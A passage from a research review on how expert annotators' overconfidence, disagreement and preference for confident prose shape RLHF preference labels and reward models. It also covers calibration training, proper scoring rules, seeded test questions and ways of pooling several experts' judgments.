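Experts could still be overconfident about how often their colleagues will agree with them. If two experts agree on 60% of items, their predictions that the other will agree should average 60%. This is stricter than the bound on accuracy, which would allow them to be 80% sure of being right. It also holds whether they disagree because of values, mistakes or chance. Any of the three psychiatrists who expected the other two to give the same score much more than a third of the time was overconfident in this sense.

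An expert who makes this mistake may write soft labels that are too strong, even if the disagreement is entirely about values.

### Value conflicts and explicit criteria

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 medical cases with more than one reasonable answer, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, and asked 25 physicians to choose between two recommendations. In 24 of the cases, neither option got more than 70% of the votes. The median level of disagreement corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. With that split, a physician in the majority should expect 71% of the others to agree, and a physician in the minority only 25%. Chandak and colleagues selected difficult dilemmas, so these results show how far physicians can differ over values but not how often they do so in ordinary annotation.

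Physicians also disagreed about which values were at stake. Eight of them labeled each recommendation as promoting, violating or being neutral toward four values: respecting the patient's wishes, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and fairness. On average, two physicians gave the same label 59% of the time. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician thought the recommendation affected the value and the other chose "neutral". They gave opposite labels in only about 7% of all comparisons. Because physicians often disagreed about whether a value was affected at all, it is difficult to sort expert disagreements neatly into differences in values and errors.

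More explicit questions can produce more agreement. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no questions about chatbot answers to people with psychosis, including whether the answer validates a delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. Two raters independently applied the questions to 64 answers and reached a kappa of 0.80. The German physicians reached 0.61, though on a different task.

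However, the two raters had no clinical training, only guidance from clinicians. Their agreement shows that two people can apply the questions in the same way, but not that psychiatrists would agree on what makes an answer safe. For example, one of the questions treats challenging a delusion as unsafe, yet the paper also cites guidelines that encourage clinicians to help patients re-evaluate their beliefs. With explicit criteria, whoever writes the questions makes some of the value judgments that annotators would otherwise make.

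Jafari and colleagues could have split their boundaries factor in a similar way, for example by asking separately whether the answer says that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. Much of the dispute between A and C would then have been about facts that anyone can check. They might still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but that disagreement would have appeared separately in the data.

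### Experts who disagree with themselves

Suppose half of a group of physicians choose answer A and half choose answer B. Every physician might effectively be tossing a coin, half might always choose A and the other half always B, or they might all think the answers are equally good but have to pick one because the form requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that if each label is anonymous and annotators must choose, the data can't be used to distinguish between these situations. Yet these situations justify very different levels of confidence. A physician who always chooses A can be nearly certain of doing so again, but one who is tossing a coin should be only 50% sure of making the same choice again.

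Asking the same person twice can separate lasting disagreement from unstable judgment. Code a choice of B as 1 and a choice of A as −1. Each physician has an average choice over many hypothetical repetitions. Let μ be the mean of these averages across physicians and τ their variance. Two labels differ with probability (1 − E)/2, where E is the expected product of the labels. For two different physicians, E is μ². For two labels from the same physician, it is μ² + τ. Subtracting gives

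disagreement between people − disagreement within one person = τ/2

For example, if two physicians disagree on 40% of pairs and each changes 15% of their own choices on a second look, lasting differences account for 25 percentage points of the disagreement. The formula assumes that the second look is independent of the first, so a physician who remembers the earlier choice may seem more consistent than they are. Lasting differences can also come from repeated mistakes rather than values. Repeated labels can't show how often annotators see no difference between the answers. Saravanan and colleagues show that measuring this requires giving annotators the option not to choose.

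Jafari and colleagues can't do this subtraction because each psychiatrist rated each answer only once. Lin and colleagues had experts rescore some proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose and 25% fell by one point. If each proposal had one right score, the experts' average accuracy over the two rounds was at most 69%. But Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores they compared, and the percentages could come from as few as eight. The experts may also have changed their minds for good reasons.

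People sometimes answer without having a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of research on surveys and decision-making to argue that this is common in RLHF data. Their evidence comes from two general datasets, not from panels of experts. One participant rated the same exchange of greetings between a user and a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, though the requests differed mainly in wording.

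Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from the dataset of harm ratings. For 18.6% of prompts, this flipped the majority's judgment of whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent ones did.

The new labels aren't necessarily better, because removing annotators at random would also flip some close votes. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 will automatically look consistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this kind of filtering improves reward models.

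Experts may also lack settled preferences when a question is new to them. A psychiatrist may have firm views on treating suicidal patients but never have had to decide how a chatbot should describe its limits. Rater C's nearly uniform scores on boundaries might reflect a long-held philosophy, or a rule that C adopted in the first few ratings and then applied to the rest. In the second case, C might feel very sure of each score and still choose a different rule a few months later. Asking C to score some of the same answers again could help show which explanation is right.

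## Do annotators reward answers that sound confident?

Crowdworkers seem to give lower ratings to answers that express doubt, and current reward models clearly score such answers lower. It is less clear whether doctors and other specialists also rate them lower, because the large studies of their preferences did not vary how confident the answers sounded.

An annotator's certainty about a label is different from a preference for confident prose. A physician might admit to not knowing which of two answers about dabigatran and atorvastatin is better, and pick the one that sounds more authoritative. This physician is not overconfident, but such labels can still teach a chatbot to sound sure when it is wrong. If another physician is far too sure of every label but doesn't care about tone, that overconfidence would have to affect the reward model in some other way, such as through ratings of how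 strongly the physician prefers an answer.

### When an overconfident expert rejects the hedged answer

Overconfidence about the facts can also lead an expert to prefer confident prose. Suppose the evidence supports a 65% chance that a patient can safely take both drugs. One answer conveys that chance ("probably safe, but check with your pharmacist"), and another says flatly that the combination is safe. A physician who doesn't care about tone wants the more accurate answer, and measures an answer's error as the squared difference between the probability it conveys and the truth (1 if the combination is safe, 0 if not). If the physician believes the chance is p, the expected error of an answer that conveys q is

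(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term is the same for both answers, so the physician prefers the one whose q is closer to p. The flat answer conveys 100%, so the physician prefers it if p is above 82.5%. A well-calibrated physician with p at 65% therefore picks the hedged answer, while an overconfident physician with p at 95% picks the flat one. If the combination turns out to be dangerous, the overconfident physician has rejected the only answer that contained a warning.

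A developer who sees only the label can't tell whether the physician chose an answer because it sounded confident or because it matched a view the physician holds firmly. Telling annotators to ignore tone would help only in the first case.

### Crowdworkers and other readers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make several language models answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers checked the answers for factual errors, with instructions to use Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a sample themselves:

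| Style of answer | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in the authoritative answers about twice as often as in the cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found errors less often in the authoritative answers. The researchers' percentages are rough because the sample included only about 60 answers per style, but the crowdworkers underestimated the error rate of the authoritative answers by a factor of about ten.

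Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the assertiveness and quality of answers, and the two ratings correlated at 0.68. This doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the quality ratings, since better answers may also sound more assertive. The crowdworkers weren't specialists, and models in 2023 made more obvious mistakes than current ones.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues looked for a similar bias in four preference datasets. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). So annotators seemed to penalize doubt without rewarding explicit claims of certainty.

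An answer can seem confident without claiming certainty. In another of their experiments, 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI's answers to hard geography questions and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on answers with plain openings like "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, as often as on answers whose openings claimed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

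Annotators may reject hedged answers because they are more often wrong, rather than because of their tone. When Zhou and colleagues gave chatbots multiple-choice questions, the answers were right 32% of the time when they expressed doubt and 53% of the time when they expressed certainty. An annotator who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject hedged answers more often than confident ones.

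*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. Hedging only the AI's wrong statements reduced people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34%. When the hedges instead followed the AI's own uncertainty, 69% of them fell on wrong statements and the rest on correct ones. People accepted correct statements 49% of the time with a hedge and 87% without one, though the differences in this part of the experiment weren't statistically significant. An annotator who can check a statement is mistaken to discount it for being hedged, although doing so is sensible for a reader who can't check it.

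Mild hedges may not make an answer sound less confident. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical chatbots, users rated answers as confident even when the wording was tentative, as in "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration." But the tentative and firm answers were about different health problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

### Clinicians

The largest relevant dataset from domain experts contains 26,804 blind comparisons of chatbot answers by more than 736 clinicians. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) compares the clinicians' choices with the ratings they gave the same answers. Ratings of how well each answer managed uncertainty are available for 3,807 comparisons. The clinicians rated their chosen answer better than the other on this criterion in 54.7% of these comparisons, the same in 41.3% and worse in 4.0%. When they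 rated the two answers differently, they preferred the one they rated higher 93% of the time.

This is evidence against a strong preference for answers that the clinicians recognize as overconfident. But a clinician who is wrongly sure of a diagnosis may reject a hedged answer and also give it a low rating for managing uncertainty, so the choice and the rating would agree. Each clinician's overall impression of an answer may also have influenced both the choice and the rating. Hosking and colleagues found this effect among crowdworkers, who marked off-topic answers as less factual even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

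Elhassan and colleagues instead emphasize that length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (a pseudo-R² of 0.588 against 0.551, where 0 means no better than guessing). They call the first group "surface" features, but a complete answer may be medically better because it includes a warning. The two groups also overlap heavily, since all the features together reached only 0.731. Refusals and advice to seek care barely predicted the choices, perhaps because few answers contained either.

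*MedArena* (2026), another collection of clinicians' preferences, found that bold text and lists were related to which answers clinicians preferred. Longer answers also won more often, but length had no clear effect after controlling for other features. This suggests that presentation can influence specialists too, but neither study compared hedged and unhedged versions of the same answer.

### Reward models

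In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including four near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of the answers. All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer with the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

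Fein and colleagues could remove much of reward models' bias against hedged answers without retraining. They averaged a model's internal activations separately for hedged and direct answers, took the difference as a "hedging" direction, and subtracted that direction before the model computed its score. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, so the penalty for hedging is fairly separate from what the models use to judge quality.

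A biased reward model doesn't prove that its annotators had the same bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with people and found that the models favored vague statements much more than people did. AI systems that supply preference labels can favor either confident or hedged answers. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven language models scored hedged job-interview answers 0.4 to 1.3 points lower than confident ones. But *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset of answers about images, rated by OpenAI's GPT-4V, and found 1.48 times as many hedges in preferred answers as in rejected answers of similar length.

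### Correcting a reward model's taste for confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested numerical confidence by attaching a random score, such as "Confidence: 9", to each answer in nearly 3,000 pairs from RewardBench. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. A good reward model should reward a high score on the better answer and a low score on the worse one.

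When two copies of an answer differed only in their confidence score, ArmoRM, a public reward model, usually rated the copy with the high score above the one with the low score. It did so 97% of the time for the better answer in a pair and 87% of the time for the worse one. Without confidence scores, ArmoRM rated the better answer higher in 92% of pairs. This fell to 41% when the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse one had a high score. A chatbot trained with DPO, which can also serve as a reward model, had a weaker bias. It rated the high-confidence copy higher about 60% of the time, for both better and worse answers.

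Leng and colleagues then tried two corrections to training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training on copies of the same answer with high and low confidence scores:

loss = −ln σ(chosen, high − chosen, low) − ln σ(rejected, low − rejected, high)

Each term in parentheses is a difference between two rewards. The loss falls when the model gives higher rewards to confidence on chosen answers and to doubt on rejected ones. After this training, one reward model's preference for high confidence fell from 97% to 64% on better answers and from 94% to 38% on worse ones. Its ability to rank ordinary pairs barely changed.

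The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, computes the reward r, and adjusts it:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5)

Here a is a running average of past rewards and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If a is 0, an answer with a reward of 1 gets 1.8 if it states 90% confidence and 0.2 if it states 10%. An answer with a reward of −1 gets −1.8 at 90% confidence and −0.2 at 10%.

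The table averages the published results for Llama3-8B, a small open model, reasoning step by step on six sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last column shows resolution, which is the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Right answer more confident |
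|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 58.3% | 34.8 | 57.0% |
| Ordinary PPO | 64.4% | 29.8 | 57.9% |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 63.9% | 34.8 | 53.8% |
| PPO-M | 66.1% | 25.6 | 57.3% |
| PPO-C | 65.8% | 20.8 | 57.5% |

Both corrections reduced calibration error without reducing accuracy, mainly by bringing the model's stated confidence closer to its average accuracy. But that confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than it did with ordinary PPO. A version of PPO-M for DPO, tested on another small model, Mistral-7B, improved this separation from 56% to 66% and reduced calibration error from 32.9 to 18.4 points. Some of that gain came from the extra preference data, since ordinary DPO on the same data reached 61% and 24.1 points.

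Neither correction protects against overconfident experts. PPO-M trains the reward model to score the chosen answer higher when it is stated with more certainty. If physicians chose a wrong answer about dabigatran, the model would learn to reward stating that answer confidently. PPO-C has the same weakness, because the reward it adjusts comes from the same labels. It also compares rewards across different questions, and preference pairs don't determine how those rewards compare.

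### Damage from the training objective

Reinforcement learning might make a model overconfident even if no annotator or reward model liked confident prose. Suppose a model must say whether its own answer is correct, answers of this kind are right 60% of the time, and it earns 1 point for a correct assessment and 0 otherwise. If it says "yes" with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

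The expected reward is highest when q, the model's probability of saying "yes", is 1, so training pushes the model toward always saying "yes". Supervised training on the true assessments instead maximizes 0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.6. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model would limit the push toward certainty.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared three ways of training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the same questions: supervised training, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to PPO. The rewards and preference pairs came from known correct answers, so human preference for confident answers could not influence this training. Confidence here means the probability the model assigned to its answer, or to "yes" when asked if the answer was correct.

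| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Right answer more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 16.3 | 80.6% |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 3.4 | 87.9% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5 | 80.9% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 | 78.5% |

On the 10% of yes-or-no reading questions where each model was least confident, the GRPO model averaged 97% confidence and was right 60% of the time. The supervised model averaged 61% confidence and was right 58% of the time.

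The paper concludes that reinforcement learning and DPO cause overconfidence, but its experiment doesn't quite show this. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, and further GRPO or DPO slightly reduced its calibration error. The results show that supervised training can repair calibration and that the other two methods mostly don't. The DPO comparison is also unusual because the rejected answers to math and trivia questions were empty.

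### Telling the causes apart

Both explanations predict that chatbots sound more confident after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhou and colleagues found this in older GPT models. Output from the versions without such training contained more expressions of doubt than certainty, while the version with it produced more expressions of certainty. This result therefore doesn't show which explanation is correct.

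The comparison between PPO-M and PPO with requests for confidence is more informative because Leng and colleagues changed only the reward model, keeping the prompts and algorithm the same. Calibration error fell from 34.8 points with PPO to 25.6 with PPO-M, so the reward model's bias caused part of the error. The remaining 25.6 points could come from the objective, from errors in the rewards, or from the starting model, which was badly calibrated before any reinforcement learning.

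A fuller test would start with a model that had never had reinforcement learning. Researchers would train three copies with reinforcement learning, using an ordinary reward model for the first, the same reward model with its bias against hedging removed for the second, and rewards for correct answers only for the third. A fourth copy would get supervised training on the answers that annotators preferred. If annotators' taste is to blame, the supervised copy should also become overconfident, and removing the reward model's bias should reduce overconfidence. If the reinforcement learning objective is to blame, even the copy rewarded only for correct answers should become overconfident. The researchers would need to measure both the confidence that the models state and the probabilities they assign, because Leng and colleagues measured only stated confidence and Xie and colleagues measured only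 assigned probabilities.

Testing whether experts' overconfidence contributes to the preference for confident answers requires a separate experiment. Experts would first state how sure they are of specific medical or legal facts, then later compare hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers about those facts. If they all penalize hedging about equally, regardless of what they believed, the cause is a taste for confident prose. If the penalty is largest among experts who were confident but wrong about the fact, their overconfidence is shaping the labels.

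## Can experts be taught or paid to state their uncertainty accurately?

Feedback has improved doctors' calibration on easy cases but not on hard ones. Payment can encourage experts to report what they believe, but it can't make those beliefs correct. Most of the experiments involved students or online workers rather than practicing experts. They tested only how well people's stated confidence matched what they knew, and none trained a reward model on the results.

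### Feedback

The simplest approach is to tell experts the right answer after each judgment. *The Effect of Performance Standards and Medical Experience on Diagnostic Calibration Accuracy* (Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 42 board-certified specialists and 43 second-year medical students. Everyone diagnosed three cases and rated their confidence, and then about half, chosen at random, saw the correct diagnoses. On three new cases, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy (0 is perfect, 1 is worst) was 0.18 for those who had received feedback and 0.26 for the others. Feedback did not change diagnostic accuracy.

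The cases were easy, though, and the specialists scored 91% on them. Anyone who learned from the feedback that they were usually right could have improved their calibration by reporting high confidence every time. Among the specialists alone, the mismatch was 0.14 with feedback and 0.18 without, a difference that could well be due to chance.

Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, gave the same kind of feedback on harder cases. They asked 69 first-year general practice residents to diagnose 12 written cases, and showed half of them the correct diagnosis after each one. Accuracy was 43% with feedback and 42% without, and calibration did not improve. The feedback seems to have lowered confidence mostly when the residents were right. On a nine-point scale, residents who got feedback were 0.6 points less confident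 than the others in their correct diagnoses, but only 0.2 points less in their wrong ones. Kuhn and colleagues suspect that seeing their own mistakes made the residents more cautious about everything.

An explanation may help more than the bare answer. For *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) recruited 125 Dutch medical students who were starting their clinical internships. The interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays with no feedback, with a right-or-wrong message, or with the correct diagnosis and an explanation of how to recognize it. All of them then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback:

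| Feedback during practice | Accuracy on new X-rays | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% |
| Correct diagnosis and explanation | 68% | 64% |

Feedback removed the interns' average overconfidence by raising their accuracy rather than lowering their confidence. Their confidence also became a better predictor of who was accurate, explaining 5% of the variation in accuracy among interns without feedback, 12% with right-or-wrong feedback and 19% with explanations. Difficult X-rays showed no such gain, although the test included only two. Experienced radiologists would have less to learn from 20 X-rays, so their calibration might not improve in this way.

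Training can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *POCUS*, a study of training in ultrasound diagnosis of gallbladder disease, traditional teaching raised participants' confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Computer-based training with repeated feedback raised both. A vendor that trains its annotators should therefore test them afterward, not just ask whether they feel prepared.

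Even when practicing doctors learn to give better probabilities, they may still make the same choices. Poses (1992), in *Controlled Trial Using Computerized Feedback to Improve Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, describes a computer program that used statistical feedback to teach 14 experienced physicians a rule for predicting strep throat. Poses, Cebul and Wigton (1995), in *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, studied prescriptions after clinicians at a university health service were trained to judge the probability of strep throat. The clinicians' overestimates fell markedly, but they prescribed antibiotics to 40% of patients with sore throats after the training, up from 34.5% before it, a difference that could be due to chance. If annotators respond similarly, training would improve their soft labels but leave their hard labels unchanged.

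### Looking for reasons to be wrong

Another approach is to make people argue against their own first answer. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration in dermatology* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 61 final-year medical students in Brazil. Each student had 30 seconds to diagnose a skin condition from a photograph. One group then spent three and a half minutes listing features for and against the diagnosis and considering two alternatives, while the other group did a crossword. Both groups then gave a final diagnosis.

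The students who reflected got 49.7% of the final diagnoses right, compared with 38.4% for those who did the crossword. About half of that gap existed before the reflection, when the groups scored 46.0% and 40.5%. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 15 points after reflection and 20 points after the crossword, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the harder half of the photographs, both groups were overconfident by more than 35 points.

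In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), 241 online workers predicted people's incomes from short profiles. One group had to name features that pointed to the opposite answer and the most likely reason they could be wrong. Another group first made 20 practice predictions, seeing the right answer each time and a chart of their confidence against their accuracy. Both groups were more accurate and better calibrated than a control group, though the second group's extra practice might explain some of its gain. The control group had the worst calibration but was more satisfied than either of these groups that its confidence was appropriate. Asking annotators whether they are well calibrated is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

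Reflection has a weaker record among professionals. Listing reasons for failure did not reduce overconfidence, on average, among the lawyers described earlier. Reflection also takes time, and the online workers found it more mentally demanding than the other methods. It may still be worth paying for on difficult items because it can correct the answer itself, even if the annotator remains too sure of it.

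### Paying for honest confidence

A third group in *Are You Really Sure?* could bet up to ten coins on each prediction, winning or losing the amount they bet. Betting improved their accuracy but not their calibration. The researchers suggest the stakes were too low, since ten coins were worth only five cents. The bet also gave people no reason to match their stake to their confidence. Someone who is 70% sure expects to gain 0.4 coins for every coin they bet, and someone who is 51% sure expects to gain 0.02, so both should bet all ten.

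A proper scoring rule solves this problem, because people get the best expected result by reporting exactly the probability they believe. The best-known one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the chosen answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Suppose a physician believes there is a 70% chance that answer B is right. If the physician reports a probability of q, the expected penalty is

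0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q²

An honest report of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 95% reduces the penalty if B is right but increases it more if B is wrong, so the expected penalty rises to 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.2725. Reporting 50% is also worse than reporting 70%, with a penalty of 0.25.

However, the rule only rewards physicians for reporting what they believe. A physician who believes 95% but is right 70% of the time will report 95%, expecting an average penalty of 0.0475 and getting 0.2725. Poor scores may eventually make the physician more cautious, but then the scoring is working as feedback. Without that feedback, payment corrects only deliberate exaggeration, and nobody has shown that this is the main reason experts' labels are too certain.

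The Brier score also requires someone to know which answer is right, and for most preference pairs nobody does. A developer could score physicians against the majority's choice instead, but physicians would then do best by reporting the probability that the majority picks B. A physician who is 70% sure that B is right but thinks that 95% of panels would choose it should report 95%.

Peer prediction tries to encourage honest reports without an answer key by rewarding those that correlate with other people's in ways that guessing or lying would not produce. Its guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) that traditional methods assume people value every extra point of their score equally, which is not true if, say, they get a bonus only for passing a threshold. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026),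 which applies peer prediction to language models, presents a classic proof that participants benefit from reporting honestly when they all start with the same prior beliefs, but calls that assumption unrealistic. Physicians who trained in different specialties or use different drug databases would probably violate it. Even if everyone reported honestly, they could all be wrong.

### Seeded questions

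A developer can create a partial answer key by mixing in seeded questions, whose answers it already knows. Annotators can't tell which questions are seeded, so they have a reason to answer all of them honestly. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule for tasks in which workers can skip a question. The developer picks a confidence threshold T. The bonus starts at a fixed amount, and each seeded question multiplies it by

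- 1/T for a correct answer,
- 1 for a skip,
- 0 for a wrong answer.

Each correct answer to a seeded question multiplies the bonus by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. A worker who is right with probability p therefore expects an answer to multiply the bonus by p/T, so answering raises the expected bonus only if p is above T. If T is 75%, there are three seeded questions, and the largest possible bonus is $10, the bonus starts at $10 × 0.75³, or $4.22. Three correct answers earn $10, while two correct answers and a skip earn $7.50. Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only rule that both encourages honest skipping and pays the minimum to someone whose every attempted answer is wrong. They also extend it to several levels of confidence.

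They tested both versions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with nine tasks such as labeling images and transcribing speech. Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on the ones they answered than workers who had no skip option and were paid a fixed amount per correct answer, and the cost was similar or lower. In the version with confidence levels, the more confident answers were right more often. But the comparison with fixed pay changed both the payment and the form, so the skip option alone may account for much of the drop in errors. The workers weren't experts, and every question had a definite answer.

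Under this rule, an overconfident physician who feels 90% sure but is right 65% of the time will expect answering to increase the bonus by 20%, when on average it reduces the bonus by 13%. Shah and Zhou simulated workers who misjudge their own accuracy, but assumed they were as likely to underestimate it as to overestimate it. The simulation therefore doesn't show how well the rule works for people who are consistently overconfident.

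Seeded questions are more useful for measuring overconfidence than for reducing it. If an expert answers 100 seeded questions at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, the standard error is four points, so the ten-point gap between confidence and accuracy is probably real. But if one item in twenty is seeded, the expert has to label 2,000 items at that confidence level to answer 100 seeded questions. The developer can use the results to give the expert feedback or to decide how much to weight the expert's labels.

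The choice of seeded questions matters as much as their number. Developers tend to choose questions with obvious answers, but experts are most overconfident on hard ones. A physician might get every obvious question right and still be badly overconfident about disputed drug interactions. Better seeds would be hard questions that later evidence has settled, such as what skin condition a photograph shows when there is a biopsy result, or how a court would rule in a dispute that has since been decided. Seeded questions still can't test whether experts are overconfident about tone or values, where there is no correct answer to check against.

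### Paying preference annotators

Two papers from 2025 apply these ideas to preference data. Both are mainly about whether annotators make an effort, which matters for overconfidence only when annotators skip a check because they feel sure.

*How Humans Help LLMs* works out how well its repeat-labeling check, described earlier, reveals effort. Suppose an annotator judges a share η of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If a careful annotator changes their choice with probability δ/2, the two labels for a repeated item agree with probability

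1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Suppose 70% of qualified people prefer answer B. A careful annotator will then agree with a careful inspector only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and someone flipping coins will agree with the inspector 50% of the time. On three of the four datasets the paper examines, an inspector would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even under optimistic assumptions. If careful annotators repeat their own choices 95% of the time, asking each annotator to label the same items twice distinguishes careful annotators from coin flippers much better.

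But an annotator who truly can't decide between two answers might fail this check. The median radiologist in the mammogram data repeated 79% of their diagnoses. A developer who expected careful people to repeat 95% would conclude that this radiologist was careful on only 64% of the cases and guessed at random on the rest. Paying for consistency could therefore encourage annotators to follow rigid rules.

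The same paper compares a fixed bonus for passing the check with pay that rises steadily with the agreement rate. Under either scheme, the developer does worse than if it could observe effort directly. Checking four times as many items cuts that loss to about a quarter with steadily rising pay, but only to slightly under half with the fixed bonus. This is a mathematical result about annotators who weigh money against effort, and it doesn't cover whether their confidence is accurate.

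Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, seed the annotation work with test questions. They argue that these questions should have near-certain answers and look like the rest of the work. To find them, they use an existing reward model to pick pairs with very large score gaps, and they suggest that human experts then screen the selection.

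In one experiment, 90 online workers each chose the safer answer in nine pairs and were offered a bonus for getting two seeded pairs right. For half of the workers, the seeded pairs looked normal. For the rest, the same pairs included an instruction to select a particular answer. With normal-looking seeds, workers who got both right scored 92.2% on the other seven pairs, and those who missed at least one scored 81.1%. With the instructions, the scores were 90.3% and 83.3%. The normal-looking seeds separated good and bad annotators somewhat better, but the experiment was small. Because every worker was offered the bonus, the experiment can't show whether the bonus improved anyone's work.

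Using a reward model to choose the seeds could turn a confident mistake it learned from earlier physicians into an official answer, and physicians who know better would then lose their bonus. The human screening would prevent this only if the screeners don't share the mistake.

### What the form asks

The wording of the form affects whether anyone can measure calibration. Kuhn and colleagues counted a confidence rating of 7 out of 9 as full confidence, while Nederhand and colleagues counted 7 out of 10 as medium confidence. Whether a doctor who says "7" is overconfident therefore depends partly on the researchers' cutoffs. A rating of "much better" has the same problem, and it can also refer to either the size of the difference or the annotator's confidence. A form could at least separate these two meanings by asking how much better the answer is and, in another question, how likely the annotator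 is to be right.

Stating confidence as a probability avoids the need for cutoffs, and the dermatologists and NATO officials described earlier were able to do it. But it doesn't make people calibrated, and many medical practitioners made large errors in a simple probability problem. Kuhn and colleagues suggest describing confidence levels by what a doctor would do, such as consulting a colleague, but they did not test this.

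Experts also need a way to decline a question. The form should separate "outside my competence" from "the answers are equally good", because the developer should send the first item to another specialist but can train on the second as a tie. The German physicians who graded exam answers used such an option, but that study did not compare forms with and without it. An annotator who is paid only for completed labels also has a reason to guess. Shah and Zhou prove that if a worker who skips everything gets only the minimum payment, no payment rule can give someone who knows none of the answers a financial reason to skip them all.

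Finally, the form should record each expert's choice and confidence before any discussion, so that adjudication doesn't erase the original disagreement. Discussion may also raise confidence more than accuracy. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes an experiment by Oskamp in which clinicians received information about one patient in stages. Their confidence rose substantially with each stage, but their accuracy improved only modestly. Colleagues' arguments might have a similar effect, although Oskamp's clinicians were reading a case file rather than talking to one another. If the form also collects a second rating after the discussion and keeps both, the developer can use seeded questions to check which is better calibrated.

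## How should the judgments of several experts be combined?

If a developer has no record of the experts' accuracy, a majority vote is a good default. In tests on general practitioners, it beat following the most confident doctor. If there is a record, the developer can correct each expert's stated confidence and then add up the evidence, as long as the experts don't share too many mistakes. The medical studies of pooling test only whether combined judgments are correct. Developers currently combine judgments in very different ways, and according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), their technical reports often justify the choice only partly or not at all.

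### Three physicians, one pair

Suppose answer X warns a patient not to take dabigatran with atorvastatin, and answer Y reassures the patient. Physician A is 95% sure that X is better. Physicians B and C are each 70% sure that Y is better.

If three physicians give X probabilities of 95%, 30% and 30%, a majority vote chooses Y, by two to one. Following the most confident physician gives X. Averaging the three probabilities gives 52%, which barely favors X.

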